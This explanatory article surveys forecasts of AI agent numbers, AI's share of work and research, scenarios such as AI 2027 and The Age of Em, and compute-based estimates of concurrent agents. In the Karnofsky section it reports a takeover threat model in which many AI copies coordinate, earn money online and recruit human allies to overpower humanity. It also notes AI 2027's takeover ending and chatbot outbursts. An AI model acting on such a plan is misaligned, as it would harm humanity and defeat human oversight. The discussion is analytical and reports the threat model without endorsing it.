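# Could AI agents outnumber people and do most of the world's work and research?

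## What do the scenarios claim, and how is an AI share measured?

AI agents are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a faulty program reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Companies began to sell such systems widely in 2024 and 2025, and some researchers, economists and technology executives expect them to take over much of what human workers do. Their scenarios make three claims, any of which could come true without the other two: that agents will outnumber human workers, do most of the work that now earns people a wage, and do most scientific research.

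The population claim is only about the number of agents, so ten billion agents that sorted email and booked restaurants would satisfy it while leaving most human jobs roughly as they are. In *The Invisible Economy* (2025), Ayush Chopra, a doctoral researcher at MIT, expects tens of billions of agents to be acting on people's behalf within a decade, which would mean more agents than people. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones.

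The labour claim concerns work that employers pay people to do. RAND, an American policy research institute, places it at one end of a range that runs from "Tool World", where AI only assists human workers, to "Agent World", where AI is fully autonomous and can replace them completely. The Agent World economy is three times as large by 2045, but this assumes that developers make such systems safe, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

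Faster research could matter even if few people lost their jobs, because new technology reaches the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI that can speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In its summary, Forethought expects a century's worth of progress within ten years, partly because the cognitive labour that AI models supply is growing more than twentyfold a year.

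### What counts as an agent

Writers on AI agents define them differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as a system that can adapt as it works through complex tasks, use tools and affect its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield, 2025) emphasizes duration, describing an agent as a system that plans and carries out complex tasks over long periods without close supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies four tests instead of choosing a definition. A system must make consequential decisions without constant user input, break a high-level goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. At the end of 2025, thirty products passed these tests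 and some further ones about reach and availability.

Thirty is the number of products, but one product can run in millions of places at once. Estimates of an agent population count running sessions, and they start from hardware. Engineers measure computing capacity, or compute, in arithmetic operations or in numbers of a reference chip. Developers use compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which means running the trained model to do work. Each further copy of a trained model needs only inference, which the training chips can also do. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who relies on this to argue that the resources that trained a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

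A concurrent agent is one continuously running session of a model. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built a test to count them. The test loads a set of chips with recorded coding sessions, thousands at a time, and finds the largest number the chips can run while still producing text at a minimum speed of 30, 100 or 300 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than the average word. The same chips can run fewer agents at higher speeds, so a figure for concurrent agents means little without the speed and the model. One request can also start many sessions, because agents can delegate tasks to other agents, an ability listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Whether to count a lead agent with forty helpers as one worker or forty-one is a matter of choice.

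A headcount of AIs can greatly understate how much work they do if they think faster than people. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed fictional scenario, a leading company deploys about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Measured by thinking time, those copies equal about 50 million workers, or 150 million if the copies run around the clock and people work eight hours a day.

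The digital worker, a unit designed to get round this, is the amount of AI activity that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number of tokens in that day in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses the tokens an AI needs to do the same work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's worth. The second estimate is therefore 3 to 33 times the first, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI has a correspondingly huge range.

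The definition counts only work "on tasks the AI can do", so seven million digital workers could not fill seven million jobs, because the model could not do everything those jobs involve. Epoch AI also points out that the comparison group matters a lot. Seven million is small compared with the world's workforce but far more than the 10,000 or so employees of the frontier AI companies, so the research claim could come true inside those companies while the labour claim is still a long way off.

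Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove most or all of the qualification about tasks, depending on the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The *International AI Safety Report* requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo's definition best fits the labour claim. In his *We Won't be Missed* (2025), AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with compute, including physical work, since computers can control machines. This requires only that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute. Even AGI in this strict sense does not settle who does the work, because a task that AI could do may still go to a person if the compute is worth more elsewhere.

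### Share of what?

Suppose a firm has 100 people who each work 8 hours a day and 400 agents that each run for 2 hours a day. An hour of human work costs $50, and an hour of agent time costs $1.

| Measure | People | Agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Hours per day | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| Labour cost per day | $40,000 | $800 | about 2% |

A journalist could truthfully report any of the three percentages as the AI share of this workforce. The cost share falls as AI gets cheaper. If an agent-hour dropped to 50 cents and nothing else changed, the agents would do as much work as before but account for only 1% of cost. The price gap in the example is plausible. Epoch AI puts an hour of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer, and the same piece of work at $1 to $10 for GPT-5. These are prices for a finished task, which are more informative than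 hourly prices because an agent-hour may yield far more or far less than a human one.

AI's share can also be measured through income. Agents aren't paid wages, so the $800 goes to whoever owns the model and the chips. Economists therefore look at the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to human workers as pay. Suppose the firm sells $60,000 of output a day, pays $40,000 of that in wages, and has no other costs besides the agents. If it dismisses half its staff, doubles its agent-hours and sells as much as before, wages fall from two-thirds of sales to one-third, or $20,000, while the bill for agents rises to $1,600. Nearly all the saved wages become profit, at least until competitors do the same and prices fall. The labour share has halved, although spending on AI is still under 3% of sales.

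The share of tasks AI can do also differs from the share of jobs it can do entirely. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) relates the two with a simple formula. If AI can do a fraction β of all tasks, and a job consists of τ core tasks drawn independently from the whole range, then AI can do the entire job with probability β^τ. With ten core tasks per job, AI that can do 80% of tasks can do about 11% of jobs, rising to 60% of jobs if it can do 95% of tasks. Independence is probably too strong an assumption, since a translator's tasks resemble one another more than they resemble a nurse's. If automatable tasks cluster in the same jobs, AI can do more entire jobs than the formula predicts.

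Spending is perhaps the most practical measure of AI's share of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on computing, which should rise as AI takes over researchers' work. A laboratory can also raise that share by running bigger experiments that people designed, so it helps to separate compute for experiments from compute for running AI (inference). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models research effort as growing at the average of the growth rates of human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, each weighted by its share of spending. If inference were 5% of the budget and grew by 20%, it would add 1% to research effort, however many extra agents that bought. The paper lists no available data on the inference share. For the wider economy, Chopra noted in mid-2025 that the US Bureau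 of Labor Statistics tracks human employment and has no framework for measuring agents.

### More kinds of task, or more work on the same tasks

AI can do more work by taking on new kinds of task or by doing more of the tasks it already does. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation model of AI and the economy, distinguishes the two using economists' terms. The extensive margin is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and the intensive margin is the number of digital workers available for tasks already automated. The firm above would move along the extensive margin if it handed its invoicing to agents, and along the intensive margin if it put 800 agents instead of 400 on the customer emails that agents already answer.

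Estimates of agent numbers mostly concern the intensive margin. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a given model, but the copies can't do anything the original couldn't. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) complicates the extensive margin by noting that the list of tasks grows. App development and drone piloting are recent examples of work that technology created for people. Agents could take over another task every year and still hold a constant share of all tasks if people acquired new ones fast enough.

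### Combining AI and human work

How much an extra agent adds depends on what else production needs. Economists express this with a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. A standard one for two inputs is

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, X is AI input, H is human input, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on AI. The parameter ρ, which cannot exceed 1, governs how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote it in the form 1/(1 − ρ), the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to wages leads firms to raise their ratio of AI to human input by about 2%.

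If the elasticity is low (below 1), more AI is of little use without more people, and vice versa, just as more lorries are of little use without more drivers. If it is high, a firm can use AI for most of what people did. At ρ = 1, the highest value, AI and people are perfect substitutes, and output depends only on their weighted sum. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) equates this case with full automation. At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limiting form, X^a·H^(1−a), which has an elasticity of exactly 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates this middle case with newsletters that AI writes and people must check and edit.

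The table shows the difference when a is 0.5. Both inputs start at one unit, which gives an output of 1, and then the AI input increases while the human input stays fixed. The last column assumes that each unit of an input earns what one more unit of it would add to output.

| Elasticity (ρ) | Output with 10 times the AI | Output with 100 times the AI | Human share of income at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
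| 0.5 (−1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 (0) | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 (0.8) | 5.1 | 43 | 2% |
| Infinite (1) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 1% |

In the top row, output can never go above 2, however many agents there are. Human work is a bottleneck, an input that limits the total however much the others grow, and its scarcity means it earns nearly all the income. In the lower rows, output rises with the AI input and the human share of income collapses. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) calls the elasticity the pivotal parameter of its model, and the same could be said of most models in this field. But the estimates the paper draws on describe how older kinds of capital replace labour, which may be a poor guide to AI.

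Human pay can rise even as the human share of income collapses. In the row with an elasticity of 5, human income more than doubles, from 0.5 to about 1.06, as its share drops from 50% to 2%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that wages rise with AI in a fuller model with an elasticity of 2, unless ordinary physical capital is a poor substitute for the combination of labour and AI (an elasticity below about two-thirds).

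The formula also holds *a* fixed, so it describes adding agents to an unchanged division of labour. Once automation can spread to new tasks, a low elasticity protects the human share much less. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), as machines get better at automated tasks, spending shifts towards the tasks people still do, which economists call the Baumol effect. But automation spreads to those remaining tasks fast enough to outweigh this effect, and capital's share of income approaches 100% even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

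## What do the best-known scenarios describe?

The idea that machines could take over research from people goes back at least to 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but most later scenarios include the feedback loop he described. That loop requires only a series of machines, each more intelligent than the last, and later writers added large numbers of copies.

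### Copied people and copied models

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out in great detail what would happen if workers could be copied, though his workers are copies of people. Engineers scan a human brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, model how each type of cell behaves, and run the complete model on a fast computer. The resulting emulation, or em, thinks as the original person did and can do the same jobs. A firm that needs a thousand lawyers can copy one good lawyer a thousand times. Competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running the hardware, which is too little for a human to live on, so ordinary people retire and live off any investments they have.

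In Hanson's account, most ems descend from a few hundred very productive people, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy doubles every month or so, a rate he infers partly from the pattern of past growth. Most ems do office work in virtual reality, but others need robot bodies, because output can double monthly only if factories multiply about as fast as ems do. Hanson expected ems within a century or so. Their era would last a year or two of calendar time, which a fast em would experience as a thousand years or more. He calls this a baseline scenario, meaning the most likely consequences of one assumed technology, and he does not recommend it.

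Hanson's assumption that ems would arrive before human-level AI software has held up the worst. He asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that ordinary AI software would need two to four centuries to match people. Trained models have advanced far faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Much of his economics would still apply to any worker that firms can copy cheaply. But an em has all the abilities of the person it came from, while a trained model may be excellent at one part of a job and useless at another.

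Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the copying argument to trained models, which can run in many copies on the chips that trained them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he estimated that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Round numbers show how a figure of that size can arise. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations, and one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, and

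10^30 ÷ (3 × 10^21) ≈ 300 million copy-years.

If the training run took six months, the same chips could run 600 million copies for the next six months. That number depends on the ratio between the computation used for training and the computation needed to run each copy. If a copy needed ten times as much computation, perhaps because it reached human level only by reasoning at length about each problem, the chips could run 60 million copies over the same period.

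Karnofsky warned that hundreds of millions of AIs could overpower humanity by working together, even if none of them was cleverer than a person. They wouldn't need bodies at first, since they could earn money online and recruit human allies. The essay's argument doesn't depend on when such AIs arrive, but Karnofsky had elsewhere put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

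### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about the good that such a population could do. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a capable employee would. The copies have no bodies, but they can direct people and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei wrote that such AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

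He doesn't expect a million geniuses to make science a million times faster, because cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials take years, and some experiments can't begin until others finish. He therefore considers how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He thinks these returns are high in biology, because a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress. He suspects that scientists could have found many such tools years earlier. He concludes that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

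The tenfold figure is an informed judgement by Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist, and is not based on a model or data set. He presents the essay as a picture of what could happen if everything goes right, so it is less of a forecast than people who quote it often suppose.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario and has the nearest dates. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI. The scenario describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. The team called it their best guess and aimed for predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott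 Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Another co-author, Eli Lifland, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team saw a lack of good scenarios that try to follow events all the way through.

OpenBrain uses its models for AI research before anything else. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so it achieves in one week what would take a week and a half without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and by then every human researcher manages a team of AIs. Agent-3 automates coding in March, when 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is a better researcher than any human and thinks 50 times as fast.

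Those copies amount to 15 million researchers in thinking time, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because the company doesn't have enough chips for all the experiments they could otherwise run. The speed-up can't last indefinitely. If human researchers would have reached hard limits after five to ten more years, AIs working 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

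In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains why the team still expects such a fast transition. A sceptic can argue that a shortage of computing capacity holds back better AI, while factories and regulations hold back automation. If both are true, AI automates a little of the economy, the economy builds a few more chips, and the transition takes decades. The team disputes the first claim. About half of AI's improvement since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithmic progress became ten times as fast and everything else contributed nothing, AI would still improve five times as fast. This argument holds only if researchers can keep finding better algorithms without running ever-larger experiments, and many critics doubt that they can.

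The number of copies in the story comes from a separate calculation, the *Compute Forecast* published with AI 2027. It projects a world stock equivalent to 100 million H100s (an NVIDIA chip that is a common reference unit) by the end of 2027, of which the leading company uses 15 to 20 million. Running the million copies at 50 times human speed takes 6% of the company's share, or about one H100's worth of capacity per copy, most of it on chips specialized for inference. If the company could use all its chips this way, it would have the equivalent of about 800 million people thinking at normal speed, in the same range as Karnofsky's estimate. In the forecast, however, the company uses about six times as much capacity for the AI researchers' experiments as for running the researchers themselves.

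After the autumn of 2027 the story splits into two endings. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarizes them as an AI takeover and a utopia "(sort of)". Robots become important only in 2028, once superintelligent AI can design them and plan their factories.

### Where the scenarios differ

| Scenario | What is copied | Which sector goes first | Are robots needed? | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
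| Hanson | Scanned human minds | Nearly all paid work, within a short time | Yes, for physical jobs and to build more hardware | Ems arrive within a century or so, and their era lasts a year or two |
| Karnofsky | A trained human-level model | None in particular | Not at first | Copies are available as soon as training ends |
| Amodei | A model of Nobel Prize standard | Science, with biology as the main example | Laboratory equipment is enough to begin with | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives |
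| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Coding and research agents | AI research inside one company | Only after superintelligence | About nine months from automated coding to superintelligence |

The last two scenarios differ in speed mainly because they concern different kinds of research. Testing an algorithm requires only chips and time, while testing a drug requires cells, animals and eventually patients. It is therefore consistent to believe that AI will speed up AI research fiftyfold and biology tenfold.

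In the 2027 scenario, a few hundred thousand copies of an AI do almost all of one company's research while most people still have their jobs. AI agents therefore take over research first, and they outnumber people and do most of the world's work later, if at all. Other scenarios, including RAND's Agent World and one for 2028 by the investment research firm Citrini, begin with the wider economy.

### How the dated predictions have held up

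By December 2026, the best models fit parts of Amodei's description of powerful AI, above all in mathematics and programming, but companies still depend on people to choose research directions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports wide agreement that people's main remaining contribution is "research taste", the ability to pick good ideas and experiments. Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, so its absence doesn't refute him. His company made the stronger prediction that it would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an estimate that this was about 6% likely. Amodei's claim about biology can't be tested yet, because the five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives.

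The 2027 scenario offers far more to check, and the team that wrote it has done much of the checking. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the numerical predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing capacity, and counting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. The table lists the main items, with the team's own verdicts in every row but the last.

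| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025: companies sell agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Correct. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, fits the description |
| Mid-2025: coding agents begin to transform programming | Fairly accurate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September |
| 2025: chatbots no longer have extreme unprompted outbursts | Doubtful. The "MechaHitler" incident was partly prompted by users and partly spontaneous |
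| Late 2025: the leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Wrong. The lead among the top US companies was 0–2 months |
| Late 2025: the best models are great at helping with AI research | Partly right. They helped a lot with coding and less with the rest |
| Early 2026: AI automates much of coding | Very close, though AI's overall boost to software research was behind schedule in August |
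| Mid-2026: China merges its AI projects into one national effort | Wrong, as far as the team could tell |
| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are about six months behind | Nearly right. The gap was about seven months |
| Mid-2026: the leading company can keep out organized cybercriminals | Probably wrong |
| By mid-2026: the public pays much more attention to AI | The largest error, on the survey the team had chosen as its measure |
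| Late 2026: AI completes software tasks that take people months | Far off in the companies' own work, according to Naam |

The team graded its own forecasts and may have been lenient, but it published its misses, and anyone can look up the facts behind several of its verdicts. The scenario did best on coding agents and worst on governments and the public. Its chapter for late 2026, in which AI takes some jobs and junior software engineers have trouble finding work, is harder to grade because economists disagree about what is causing recent changes in hiring.

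The last row comes from a harsher critic, Ramez Naam. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 about AI's success on their own staff's research tasks. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure Naam adjusted upwards to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. He estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

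Part of this gap comes from how people measure tasks. The scenario uses the scale of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, but an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam credits Kokotajlo's team with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ, but a tenfold correction still leaves a gap of more than tenfold. Benchmarks also tend to use tidy problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

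Closing a hundredfold gap takes only about seven doublings. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that task length on METR's benchmark was doubling every four months, and at that rate seven doublings take a little over two years. Naam's more serious objection is that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than this between June and October 2026. If that continues, full automation would come years later. But four months is a short period to extrapolate from, and an agent that fails one long task in three can still save a researcher a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot.

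### Later, then sooner

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition excludes physical work. The April 2026 entries apply the shift of about a year and a half that the team announced that month.

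| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported the later dates the team gave in January 2026 as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. The team objected that it had never been confident, and that reporters were comparing its old most likely year with its new medians. But Kokotajlo's median had itself become more than two years later in nine months. In April he moved it to an earlier date because coding agents had improved faster than he expected, and the team's August update changed little. Lifland's views have been changing since at least 2021, when they were close to Karnofsky's and his median was 2060.

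The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this pace is five months ahead of the 2027 scenario, though three months earlier they had judged reality to be behind it.

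All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AIs. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

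These methods agree partly because several of them start from METR's uncertain estimate. In August, even the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Since it appears to have happened, either the model or the measurement was badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach a firm conclusion about where their model failed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

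Mowshowitz thinks the team was right to move its dates earlier but may have moved them too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

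## How many AI agents could the world's chips run?

Estimates of the agent population all divide one quantity by another:

number of agents = available compute ÷ compute that one agent needs

Researchers can estimate the available compute fairly well from chip sales and company disclosures. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's total stock in 2025, for example, was 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The compute one agent needs is much harder to estimate, because models differ in size and there is no agreed way to equate a model's activity with a person's. Estimates of how many agents the hardware of 2025 to 2027 could run therefore range from about 100,000 at one company to about 2 billion worldwide.

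### Tokens in a working day

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI starts from the number of tokens the company could produce. OpenAI used about 44% of its chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. Epoch AI assumed that chips running a model reach 5–30% of their maximum speed, so these could do about 10^25 useful operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

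Epoch AI also estimated the total from usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many again from software that calls the model directly, that makes 20 trillion. The median of the two approaches combined is 19 trillion tokens a day, and the number of workers depends on what that is divided by:

- 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 (a person's daily thinking, in tokens) ≈ 80 million workers
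- 19 trillion ÷ 800,000 to 8 million (what GPT-5 uses on a day's worth of software tasks) ≈ 2.4 to 24 million workers

The figure of 80 million assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. It is worth more on translation but less on software tasks, where the model uses far more tokens than a person would. Epoch AI combined different assumptions about a token's worth and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Uncertainty about OpenAI's chips explains very little of that range.

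### Operations in a brain

Some older estimates divide by the computing power of a human brain instead. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, and

10^25 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 116,000 workers.

Epoch AI rounds the brain-based estimate of 116,000 to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but Epoch AI's median of 7 million is only about 60 times larger than 116,000. The ratio is in the hundreds only if the brain figure is compared with the 80 million. Even 60 is too high for a fair comparison, because the brain calculation assumes 24 hours of thinking a day, while a digital worker does an eight-hour day. With eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

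The brain method gives low numbers because it assumes that a second of human thought takes 10^15 operations. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 8 tokens a second, which GPT-5 could generate with 1 to 5 trillion operations, hundreds of times fewer. Perhaps the brain does much more than produce words, or perhaps 10^15 is too high. Epoch AI accepts that the number is hard to estimate. With 10^13 operations a second, the method would give nearly 12 million round-the-clock workers instead of 116,000. Counting the tokens a model uses on real tasks seems the better approach, since researchers can measure those.

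### Why memory matters

Both calculations are based on how fast chips do arithmetic, but a chip that runs agents often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The model runs on a rack of 72 GB200s, which are chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

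To produce the next token, the rack must read all the parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside each processor. At 576 terabytes a second, this takes 0.87 milliseconds. One read serves every running session, but the rack must also read each session's own stored text, called the KV cache. For a session of about 8,500 tokens, that adds only 0.0005 milliseconds. So 870 sessions together would need about 1.3 milliseconds to produce one token each, compared with 0.87 for a single session. Beyond roughly 870 sessions, the processors' arithmetic becomes the limit, mainly because they must also process the text that comes in with each request. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 sessions.

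Epoch AI adjusted this theory to fit 111 benchmark runs and applied it to all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The last column below shows the results divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
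|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips could run 40 times as many sessions with short texts as with long ones. Agents usually have long texts, because everything they have read and done stays in the session. But the bottom row probably underestimates how many agents the chips could run, because Epoch AI assumed that all the input for each request has to be processed from scratch, whereas most of an agent's earlier text is already in the cache.

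### Up to 2 billion agents by the end of 2027

The most direct estimate of a world total starts with memory. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes a longer Epoch AI report that calculates how many GB300s, a later Blackwell chip, could be supplied by the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. The report then multiplies that total by the number of agents each chip can run at once. It estimates 33 to 171 million agents for the most capable models, an uncertainty of about a factor of five. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model.

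An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each concurrent agent can supply the hours of about 4.2 employees (168 ÷ 40).

| Model | Concurrent agents | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable, low estimate | 33 million | 139 million |
| Most capable, high estimate | 171 million | 718 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

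Li and Bye put the US population at 342 million, including about 100 million knowledge workers. Even at the low estimate, agents running the best models would work more hours than American knowledge workers, though they would not outnumber them. The estimate for cheap models would roughly equal the world's population in full-time equivalents, but in sessions it is well below the world's workforce of more than 3 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

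In June, Artificial Analysis announced the *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), its test of how many agents can run at once. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 sustained 57.5 concurrent agents, against 1.4 for the older H200. If the projection of 1.9 billion agents assumes a similar figure, it involves about 33 million GB300s. Each chip would then run only one to five agents using the most capable models.

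The figure of 33 million is plausible. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a 2026 news report which estimates that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips, and that the number doubles roughly every nine months. At that rate, there would be 60 to 80 million chips of all kinds by the end of 2027, many of them less powerful than a GB300.

The bigger problem is that these totals assume every chip runs agents all the time. Companies also need chips for training, experiments, recommendation systems and chatbots. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If frontier developers get a quarter of the new hardware and use 44% of it to run models, as OpenAI did, then 11% of the new hardware would be available for frontier agents. That is enough to run 4 to 19 million at once, which would work as many hours as 15 to 79 million employees.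 This estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out Google and assumes that nobody reassigns chips to agents if agents prove more profitable.

### An estimate for early 2026

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a commentator's essay, estimates in three ways how many agents the hardware of early 2026 could run. The first method assumes the equivalent of 6 million H200 chips, with 60% of them running models. Each group of eight chips produces 1,500 tokens a second after an allowance for idle time, enough for 15 agents at 100 tokens a second each, or 6.8 million agents in total. The second method divides about 10 gigawatts of available electricity by 650 watts per agent, which gives 15.4 million. The third divides the AI companies' revenue by the price of one agent's tokens for a month, which gives about 8 million.

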